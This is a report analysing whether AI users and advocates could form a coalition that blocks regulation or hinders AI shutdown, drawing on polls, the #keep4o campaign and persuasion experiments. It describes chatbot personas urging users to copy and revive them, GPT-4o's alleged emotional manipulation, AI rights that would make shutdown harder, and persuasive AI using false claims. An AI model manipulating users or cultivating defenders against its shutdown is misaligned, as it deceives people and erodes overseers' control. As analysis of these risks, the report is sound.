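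Some wins are much easier to undo than others. The next president could cancel the executive order in a day. Europe's delay has an end date, so companies that want a longer delay will have to win an extension. A federal law that stopped states from exceeding a weak national standard would be harder to reverse, because its opponents would need both chambers of Congress, usually including 60 votes in the Senate, and a president willing to sign the repeal. It would also deprive states of the practice they now get in writing and enforcing AI rules. The wording of the FRONTIER Act therefore matters, though any industry might seek this kind of entrenchment.

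The coalition scenario depends more on governments being unable to restrict AI because people can no longer manage without it. There is little sign that such dependence decided any of these fights. In the 100 articles that Birhane and colleagues analyzed, the most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation, creates red tape, and endangers the national interest. The argument that society needs AI too much for the law to hinder it was among the less common. But the articles predate most of these decisions, and people have come to rely on AI more since.

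## Surveys and local opposition: what the public and frequent AI users want

About half of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). If relying on AI leads people to defend it, opinion of AI should have improved as use spread, and the heaviest users should be the most opposed to restricting it. Surveys can test both predictions, which are part of the growth link. Surveys are also the main evidence of what most people want, which matters for the victory link. They offer only hints about entrenchment and transfer.

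### Speed, rules and trust

The polling center AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 US adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation. Human control is hard to oppose, though, and respondents didn't have to give anything up for it.

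Most people also want more regulation. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 68 percent said too little and 8 percent too much. Rutgers gave 5,154 adults a starker choice in July. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

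Many Americans have little trust in either companies or the government to handle AI. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67 percent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. AP-NORC found that 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. An industry can use that distrust, because voters who want rules but expect officials to botch them may not fight for any particular bill.

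For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or technology firms, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features to measure how much each one changed people's choices.

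People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, roughly four times the effect of either other feature. This preference was clear but not overwhelming. It was weaker in India, and in China it fell just short of statistical significance. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs, who are presumably the people legislators meet most often, leaned less toward safety than everyone else.

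Believing that AI is risky predicted support for regulating it, but left-right ideology did not. So if daily use makes AI feel safe, support for regulation could fall even if nobody's politics change.

Americans have not become more favorable toward AI so far. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, compared with 51 percent in 2024. Among adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots, the share rose from 39 to 55 percent. Opinion might have worsened more if fewer people had found AI useful, but national trends can't show whether it would have.

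### Do frequent users want less regulation?

The tables in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) give the most useful breakdown. Light users had used AI once to a few times in the past month, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
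| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users are much less pessimistic about AI, even after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. Yet most still want more regulation. The eight-point gap between heavy users and non-users in support for more regulation could be chance in groups of this size, though the same panel showed a similar gap in the spring. Heavy users are also the least likely to say that the government has done too much. Those who don't want more regulation mostly think the current amount is about right. Keeping it there would suit AI companies fairly well, because there is little regulation now.

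Suppose the whole gap exists because using AI changes people's minds, an assumption that strongly favors the growth link. If every American became a heavy user tomorrow, 63 percent would still say the government had done too little.

*New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (Washington AI Network, 2026) reported a far larger divide between frequent AI users and the public. Morning Consult polled 1,501 adults online in May for the Washington AI Network, a forum that released the results on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. The 18 percent of adults who used AI several times a day trusted the head of an AI company over their member of Congress on regulation by 44 to 34 percent, while the public as a whole preferred Congress by 34 to 26. Two-thirds of these frequent users supported a local AI data center, compared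 with 17 percent of Annenberg's heavy users.

Part of the difference may be real, because using AI several times a day is a stricter criterion than Annenberg's. But the group contained only about 270 people, and recruitment matters a great deal here. Annenberg used a probability-based panel, which Epoch AI (2026) says reduces self-selection in its own polling. People who volunteer for online surveys may be unusually fond of technology or unusually quick to agree with a pollster's suggestions. Annenberg's figures therefore deserve more weight, although there could be a devoted group of very heavy users too small to change its averages.

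Other surveys' results are mostly consistent with Annenberg's. Rutgers found that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50 percent of all adults. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), which reports a December 2025 poll of 1,000 registered voters, found that both users and non-users wanted more regulation, as did most people who viewed AI favorably. Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) reports that 73 percent of adults use AI at least monthly and 62 percent oppose building more data centers, so at least roughly 35 percent of adults do both.

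None of this shows whether using AI changes a person's opinions. People who already like AI are more likely to use it, so their favorable view may come first. Some people also have jobs that reward them for using AI. Russell and colleagues found that college graduates, white-collar workers and people with higher incomes viewed AI more favorably, and that the groups who liked it most also used it most. Annenberg's statistical adjustments account for some of these differences, but they can't show whether liking or using AI came first.

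Interviewing the same people twice helps more. Annenberg did this with 1,241 respondents and found that AI use in the spring didn't predict opposition to data centers in the summer, but it didn't publish the same test for views on regulation. Randomly assigning AI tools in an experiment can help even more, and at least one such experiment, *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), included a before-and-after question on regulating AI.

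### AI rights and attachment to one assistant

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer link between AI use and policy views. It surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI with subjective experience, meaning that a system perceives things and has feelings, such as pain, from its own point of view. Respondents who used generative AI more were more supportive of developing such systems and more opposed to banning their development.

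That fits the growth link, but it is again a correlation, and people who used AI heavily in early 2024 were probably more enthusiastic than the average user today. The public as a whole agreed, by 41 to 31 percent, that developers should never choose to build such systems, but rejected a government ban by the same margin.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked what rights a system should have if people were confident that it had subjective experience. Citizenship and voting rights were among the least popular, but 49 percent of the public supported "computing rights", which include maintenance and access to energy. This answer matters most for loss of control, because a legal right to energy would make a system hard to switch off. But the support depends on confidence that a system has subjective experience, which few people had. The median respondent put the chance that any AI system had subjective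 experience in 2024 at 5 percent, rising to 30 percent by 2034. Support for protecting the welfare of such systems was far lower than for animals and closer to support for protecting businesses.

Few people seem attached to a chatbot as a companion. In Pew's February survey, 10 percent of adults used chatbots for emotional support and 4 percent for companionship. Four percent is still around ten million Americans, enough to generate many calls to Congress.

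Most users can also switch to another chatbot. In a Pew survey, 49 percent of adults said they used any chatbot, and the shares who used each of seven chatbots add up to 116 percent. The average user had therefore tried at least two, which fits the expectation that users' dependence protects AI in general better than it protects any one developer.

### How a majority can lose

Salience, or how much voters notice and care about an issue, helps explain why a majority that wants regulation doesn't always get it. Suppose 68,000 of the 100,000 voters in a legislator's district want stricter AI rules, but only 1,000 would change their vote over it. Deleting a clause from an AI bill risks at most those 1,000 votes, and most of those voters will never hear about the clause, though the companies it affects will. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper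 argued that business usually gets its way on issues most voters ignore and often loses once they start paying attention.

In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). But AI may be becoming more important to voters. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reports that AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in March but was rising faster than any other.

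Polls that ask voters to rank issues also miss some of the concern about AI. Someone angry that a data center has raised their electricity bill will probably tell a pollster that they voted on the cost of living. And voters can act on an issue they don't rank first when it has its own ballot measure. On the day that AI was the deciding issue for 1 percent of voters, the side opposing data-center development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

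### Data centers become vivid

In December 2025, Russell and colleagues found that 36 percent of voters favored a data center in their community, 32 percent opposed one and the rest were unsure. Most had heard little or nothing about data centers. Opposition then grew quickly, reaching 49 percent in Annenberg's polling in February and March and 61 percent in June and July. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that opposition to a data center within three miles rose from 28 percent in January to 41 percent in July. Those figures come from polling for Politico by the research firm Public First, which is separate from the political network of that name.

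The measured level of opposition depends heavily on wording. Gallup found that 7 in 10 people were opposed in March, according to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), weeks before another pollster found only 34 percent. Some pollsters let people say they neither support nor oppose a data center, and a quarter of Annenberg's respondents did. The rise within a single poll series is therefore more reliable than any one figure.

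Opponents also feel more strongly than supporters. Among Annenberg's respondents, 44 percent were strongly opposed to a local data center and 5 percent were strongly in favor. Christopher Borick, a political scientist quoted by E&E News, pointed out that support falls quickly when a cost is attached, which suggests it was never very strong. The AI-favoring coalition has few volunteers on this issue.

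Public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of data center projects, according to the *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute. That sum equals about six weeks of what American companies now spend on data centers and their equipment, and some of the projects will move elsewhere. Cities including Madison, Wisconsin, and Chandler, Arizona, have turned data centers away, according to E&E News' *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers*. By August, New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones. In February, Clark and Halsey's *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (2026) judged aging grids and slow power connections a far greater obstacle than protest, but most of the growth in opposition came later.

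Politicians changed course within months. In 2025, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, boasted about Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion in his state. In 2026, facing a Republican who promised to halt data-center development, he attacked "predatory developers" and signed an order with strict new requirements, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In Wisconsin, a Republican ally of President Trump ran ads against a Democrat for welcoming data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line went on to win the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

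The companies responded by offering money, including a $1 billion fund that Meta announced for teachers, police and fire departments in places where it has or plans data centers. Such offers may win over some people. In the Morning Consult poll, 34 percent supported a local data center and 47 percent opposed it. After hearing about a full package that included lower electricity bills, 500 local jobs and school funding, 50 percent supported it and 24 percent opposed it. A town that accepts such a package gains a reason to defend the data center later, much as states came to depend on payments from tobacco companies.

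### What the counter-coalition opposes

Residents are the most visible part of the counter-coalition. As Olson's theory would predict, they have an advantage because a proposed data center has an address, a hearing date and neighbors who already know one another. But proximity can't explain most of the opposition. Only 8 percent of opponents in a May poll of 6,872 registered voters knew of a data center near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

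Populists of both parties have taken up the cause, including Steve Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left. Unions are divided. The Teamsters opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, but electricians and other building trades earn good money from the construction boom. Parents have a separate grievance about children's safety online, which 61 percent of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to harm. Religious groups often object to machines taking over human judgment. In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), for example, the Vatican argued that people must remain responsible for decisions made with AI. Of these objections, the religious one comes closest to a concern about transferring control to AI, while a construction ban mainly slows the supply of computing.

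These groups could easily split. A parent who wants age limits on chatbots may not care about groundwater, and a union might drop its objections in return for a hiring agreement. Party politics could divide them too. Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident in AI acting in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

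Surveys mostly suggest that people oppose data centers more because of their local effects than because of AI. In Gallup's March survey, half of the opponents mentioned local resources and only 14 percent mentioned negative views of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to data centers rose by 12 percentage points while opinions of AI hardly changed. If people object only to the local effects, a developer can satisfy them by reducing those effects, for example with a quieter cooling system.

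Experiments and comparisons suggest that AI matters more than those answers imply. Public First polled 2,007 adults in August for ITIF, a technology think tank that wants more data centers built. People supported data centers for online banking and video streaming by 42 to 24 percent, but were split 31 to 33 on data centers for training AI models, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). Warehouses, which are also large and ugly, had twice as many supporters as opponents. The National Security Institute compared reactions to data centers, landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants in a randomized experiment. It concluded that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but judge data centers by what they think of the AI industry.

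Safety rules also seem to reduce opposition to local data centers. In a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, opposition fell from 57 to 38 percent when the data center came with AI safety guardrails, according to AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). The institute campaigns for such guardrails, so the poll's wording may be biased.

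Both explanations are probably partly right. Many people already disliked AI but had no way to act on it, and data centers gave them something to oppose for reasons a zoning board would accept. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) reports that Sharmin Hossain, a protester at an August rally in Philadelphia, mentioned water, climate change, electricity prices and surveillance by "unaccountable tech companies". Better cooling would address only her objection about water.

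### What happens to opinion when AI is hard to give up

Most of these questions don't mention tradeoffs. Respondents who want AI kept under human control weren't told that they might wait longer for a doctor as a result. Support for other policies drops sharply when people are asked to pay for them. In a 2023 University of Chicago poll cited by E&E News, most people said they would pay $1 a month to combat climate change, but only 43 percent would pay $10 and 36 percent would pay $40.

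People also use AI in ways that differ from what they tell pollsters they want. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Yet in the Morning Consult poll, about one adult in four had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it elsewhere. Acting on a chatbot's answer about a rash is a much smaller matter than letting AI decide who gets parole, and people may treat the two quite differently. Still, the two results suggest that a majority could oppose handing decisions to AI even while many people make a habit of it.

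A better poll would ask about withdrawing a specific AI system and describe the consequences. For the invented hospital network, it might ask whether the state should suspend the triage system for six months if emergency waits would rise from ninety minutes to four hours. Pollsters could ask both patients who use the system and patients who don't, then repeat the question each year as the nurses retire. If support for suspension fell fastest where people depended on the system most, that would be much better evidence for growth and entrenchment than the current surveys provide.

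## Observation of AI users: dependence, attachment and advocacy

OpenAI has twice withdrawn a popular model from ChatGPT. The protests that followed show how some users react to losing an AI system, whereas polls can only ask people how they would react. These protests, along with records of what people ask chatbots to do for them, are the most direct evidence on whether users already act as a constituency. This evidence bears mainly on growth and a little on victory. It provides almost no information about transfer, because OpenAI stayed in charge of its model throughout.

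### Many users, fewer dependents

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users a month later, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Many people use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a pancake recipe and a novelist who has worked with it every day for a year each count as one weekly user. Only the novelist is dependent in the sense that matters for growth, because without it she would lose something she couldn't easily replace. Most of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users also live outside the United States, so they are of little use to the company in Congress, just as Airbnb's guests were of little use to it in New York.

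Personal agents could make more users dependent on AI. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

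Someone who switches chatbots mostly has to learn new habits, while someone who switches agents has to reconnect an email account, a calendar and a bank card, and tell the new agent details such as that the landlord only answers texts. But setting up an account takes minutes, so Meta's figure shows interest rather than reliance. These products are too new for anyone to have measured how hard they are to give up.

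AI researchers have mostly neglected dependence. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences for work on threats to users' thinking and mental health, and found 10 among the roughly 18,000 published in 2025. Psychologists publish elsewhere, so the total across fields is higher.

### What people hand over to Claude

The largest study of the problem comes from a company's own records. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three patterns that could leave people with less control over their own lives:

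- Claude could distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming that the neighbors are spying on him.
- A user could leave moral judgments to Claude, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- A user could let Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages, and then act on the result without much thought.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

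Severe cases were rare. Severe distortion of reality, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe pattern, compared with about 5 percent of those about society and culture and less than 1 percent of those about software.

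The study also describes some 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependence and 4,150 with moderate or severe attachment, which would each be roughly one in 400 of the sample. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, and others worried about reaching message limits. In about a quarter of the dependent conversations, the person seemed to have no other working source of support. These users might suffer most from a shutdown, but they are badly placed to organize against one.

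To look for a trend, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe patterns became more common, especially around June 2025, though they stayed below 10 percent. The increase also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward topics like relationships doesn't fully explain it. But the kind of person who rates a conversation may have changed. For example, if Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people would have complained about its code, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated.

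Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe forms of the patterns that worried the researchers. Ratings fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often because they regretted a message Claude had written for them. Ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

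This matters for version (b) of the scenario, in which AI wins allies without intending to, because companies use people's approval to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the programs that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make these patterns much more or less common. So that part of the training didn't seem to push Claude toward them, but it didn't remove them either.

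None of this measures political behavior. The researchers saw single conversations and couldn't follow a person from one to the next, so they can't say whether a dependent user would write to Congress or even vote. Only Anthropic can see the conversations, and two of the four authors worked there. Claude is also unusual among chatbots in that about 40 percent of its conversations concern software, and rates could be much higher on an app that sells companionship. The researchers published their rating instructions so that other companies could run the same test.

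### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-4o, which could talk, laugh and be interrupted, had been the default for 451 days. OpenAI removed several older models from the consumer app at the same time, and *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) says this surprised even close observers. Complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The change disrupted how some people worked, and others felt they had lost a friend.

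OpenAI gave in within days and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

That was the campaign's only clear victory. In September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT was switching them to a different model when a conversation turned emotional, even if they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI confirmed this and called it a safety measure. On January 29, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

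Campaigners objected that most ChatGPT users had free accounts and couldn't choose GPT-4o. That is a good reason not to treat the 0.1 percent figure as a measure of how much people liked the model, but it still roughly indicates how many people used it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1 percent would be several hundred thousand people, perhaps as many as 800,000.

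Far fewer people campaigned to keep GPT-4o. A petition had 21,900 signatures in February, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026), and 23,930 by October, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese account of the movement. The October count is about 3 percent of 800,000. Two weeks after OpenAI retired the model, about thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside the company's headquarters.

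The #keep4o movement also sought government help. Its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate Banking Committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving its customers. Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, included instructions for filing disability complaints with the Justice Department, on the theory that the model had served as assistive technology. There is no sign that any legislator took up the cause. The press release emphasizes a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren sent OpenAI the day before the company announced GPT-4o's retirement, but the letter was about OpenAI's finances.

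OpenAI didn't change its mind, and the campaigners gradually asked for less. In July 2026 a group led by an Austrian digital rights organization asked the company to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or at least to promise not to delete them. According to 量子位, OpenAI never replied. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid programming interface until January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

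OpenAI probably won the second time because it had prepared. It gave two weeks' notice, and most people had already moved to newer models. It had also used the complaints to make those models warmer, so the users influenced later models even though they lost the one they wanted.

Smaller protests have followed. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users called the model's planned retirement painful. In November 2026, other users started a petition addressed to OpenAI rather than Congress, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026).

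### What the protesters wanted

Two studies have analyzed posts on X that carried the #keep4o hashtag. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user mourned a persona named Rui and felt that Rui couldn't exist on any other model.

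Lai also found that posts about losing a choice were more likely to mention rights. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", 16 (52 percent) mentioned rights, compared with about 15 percent of the others. The movement's press release presents this as proof that taking away a choice makes a user twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai's data can't show that, because everyone in the sample had already joined in. They show only that coercive wording and mentions of rights tend to appear together.

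Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Only 6,270 accounts wrote them, an average of nearly ten posts each. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, the model the protesters wanted back, and has so far published only preliminary checks of how accurately it did so.

| Demands in #keep4o posts (Wu) | Share of posts with a demand |
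|---|---|
| Make OpenAI explain itself and take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop switching models or altering their behavior | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| Preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 4% |

A post could contain several demands, and the table leaves out some of the less common ones. Most demands were addressed to the company, and hardly anyone seems to have defended AI deployment itself. Many protesters were furious with an AI company and wanted the government to investigate it, which is closer to what the counter-coalition wants.

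Some of their demands would still make AI harder to control. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it held the only copy. If it had published the weights, anyone with enough computing power could have kept the model running, and neither OpenAI nor a government could have recalled it. Only 4 percent of posts with a demand asked for anything like this, but of all the demands, it would come closest to entrenchment if a company granted it for a more dangerous model.

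People who were glad to see GPT-4o go, or didn't notice, had no reason to use the hashtag, so these posts can't show how common attachment is. The movement's own survey of 604 users has the same problem, because the people most likely to answer were those who wanted the model back. In that survey, 75 percent of respondents thought GPT-4o had increased their connections with other people.

The campaign might also understate how people would react if a government shut down every chatbot, because OpenAI offered a replacement that most users accepted. But GPT-4o's warmth also provoked opposition. Several families sued OpenAI from August 2025 onward, and seven more lawsuits that November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users emotionally. Testimony from a grieving parent is likely to sway legislators more than testimony from a subscriber who misses a chatbot's tone.

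### Allies that nobody set out to win

The GPT-4o campaign is the best real example so far of version (b). OpenAI made a model that many people found warm, and some of them campaigned to keep it running. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers this a safety problem in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to save itself. The movement complains that OpenAI told the model to present its replacement as a good thing. If so, GPT-4o was arguing against its defenders on OpenAI's instructions. The posts about work also fit version (a), in which people defend AI only because they depend on it. Designers have complained about discontinued software for decades. But in Lai's sample, attachment came up twice as often as practical dependence, so the model's manner seems to have mattered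 more than its usefulness.

In 2025 some people reported chatbots that went further and asked for help. Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and described the pattern that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay posted on the web forum LessWrong. In long conversations, usually with GPT-4o, a chatbot would take on the persona of an awakened being. The user would then post prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots, save files meant to revive it later, and sometimes publish manifestos for AI rights, often in the chatbot's own words.

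This could happen without any AI planning it, although it looks like version (c), in which an AI cultivates allies on purpose. Chatbots learn from a lot of fiction about machines that become conscious, and they tend to go along with what a user seems to want. If a thousand users drew out a thousand personas, the ones that happened to ask people to copy them would spread, and the rest would disappear when the conversation ended.

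Lopez collected striking cases, so her essay can't show how common they are or how often the user suggested the idea first. Sharma and colleagues found something similar in Claude's records, which modestly supports her account. Some attached users had built files to preserve their AI partner's identity between conversations. Users also acted on false beliefs, including ideas about AI consciousness and corporate abuse of AI.

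### Groups that campaign for AI

At least one organization counts AI systems among its leaders. The United Foundation of AI Rights grew out of conversations between Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, and a GPT-4o chatbot called Maya, which helped choose the group's name. Samadi told the Guardian in August 2025 that three humans and seven AIs led the group. The Guardian called it a fringe organization, and it is not known to have affected any law. The petition *Save GPT-4o*, which had 463 signatures, ends with a sign-off on behalf of "users, developers, researchers, and companions", though "companions" may not refer to chatbots.

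Researchers who study AI welfare have had more influence, mainly by persuading Anthropic, which employs a specialist in the subject and has worked with Eleos AI Research, a small nonprofit. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it left the model available to paying users and later gave it a blog.

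Other companies have good reasons to resist, because a developer that needed a model's consent to retrain or delete it would have lost much of what it owns. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argued in August 2025 that companies shouldn't build AI that seems conscious, partly because people would then campaign for its rights. AI-rights advocates and AI companies would disagree about nearly everything, though both might oppose a government shutdown.

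State lawmakers have so far moved against legal rights for AI. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, meaning the ability to hold rights and duties in its own name. These laws also cover things like animals and bodies of water, and lawmakers were more concerned about environmental campaigns to give rivers and lakes legal rights. The laws are therefore weak evidence of a backlash against AI-rights groups, which hardly existed then. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 targets AI specifically. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar people from marrying them.

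Religious leaders have also objected. Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists on October 30, 2026, that giving AI systems rights or personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also wanted humans to oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. The AI-favoring side is small and losing on legal personhood, since a pope and three state legislatures are much more powerful than a foundation with three human leaders.

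However, a law that denies personhood to AI doesn't determine who makes decisions. The "algorithmic corporation" that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose could probably operate under such a law, because the corporation would be the legal person, not the AI systems running it.

### If AI welfare matters for its own sake

Some people worry about AI welfare for serious reasons, not because a friendly chatbot has fooled them. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that some AI systems have a realistic chance of soon being conscious or having interests of their own. If a system can suffer, its suffering matters whether or not it is made of cells. They don't claim that any existing system is conscious, but they ask companies to admit that the question is serious, start testing for features that suggest consciousness or interests, and decide in advance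 how to treat systems that might have them.

A chatbot trained on human writing will talk about its feelings whether it has any or not. This usual objection is a good reason to distrust what GPT-4o's admirers felt in conversation, and Long and colleagues would mostly agree, but it doesn't show that no AI system could ever suffer. People have often been slow to recognize suffering in animals when recognizing it would have cost them money.

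If people wrongly deny that AI systems can suffer, they might mistreat enormous numbers of them, but wrongly accepting that chatbots have a right to exist might leave people unable to switch off a dangerous one.

Some protections would avoid most of this conflict. If a company keeps a model's weights, switching the model off is more like pausing it than killing it, because someone could start it again later. Anthropic's promise to do this could therefore make shutdowns easier to accept, including for people who are attached to a model, whereas a right to keep running would make them harder to accept.

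## Experiments: whether AI systems move opinion in AI's favor

GPT-4o gained a few devoted defenders through its manner, without arguing for anything. A chatbot that argued for AI might gain far more. Researchers can test how well such arguments work by randomly assigning people to talk to a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one, so that the conversation is the only systematic difference between the groups. Most of these experiments concern other subjects, such as taxes or charity, so they are better evidence of what chatbots could do for the AI-favoring coalition than of what chatbots are doing for it now. They are mainly relevant to how the coalition might grow and win.

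### How well AI persuades when it tries

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or an AI model with instructions to persuade them, and nobody told them which.

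The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points compared with a control group that chatted about something nonpolitical. That was 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win £1,000. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

Speed seems to explain much of the AI's advantage. The models wrote almost 300 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. This would matter for AI rules because few voters could check a claim about the cost of auditing a frontier model.

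When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

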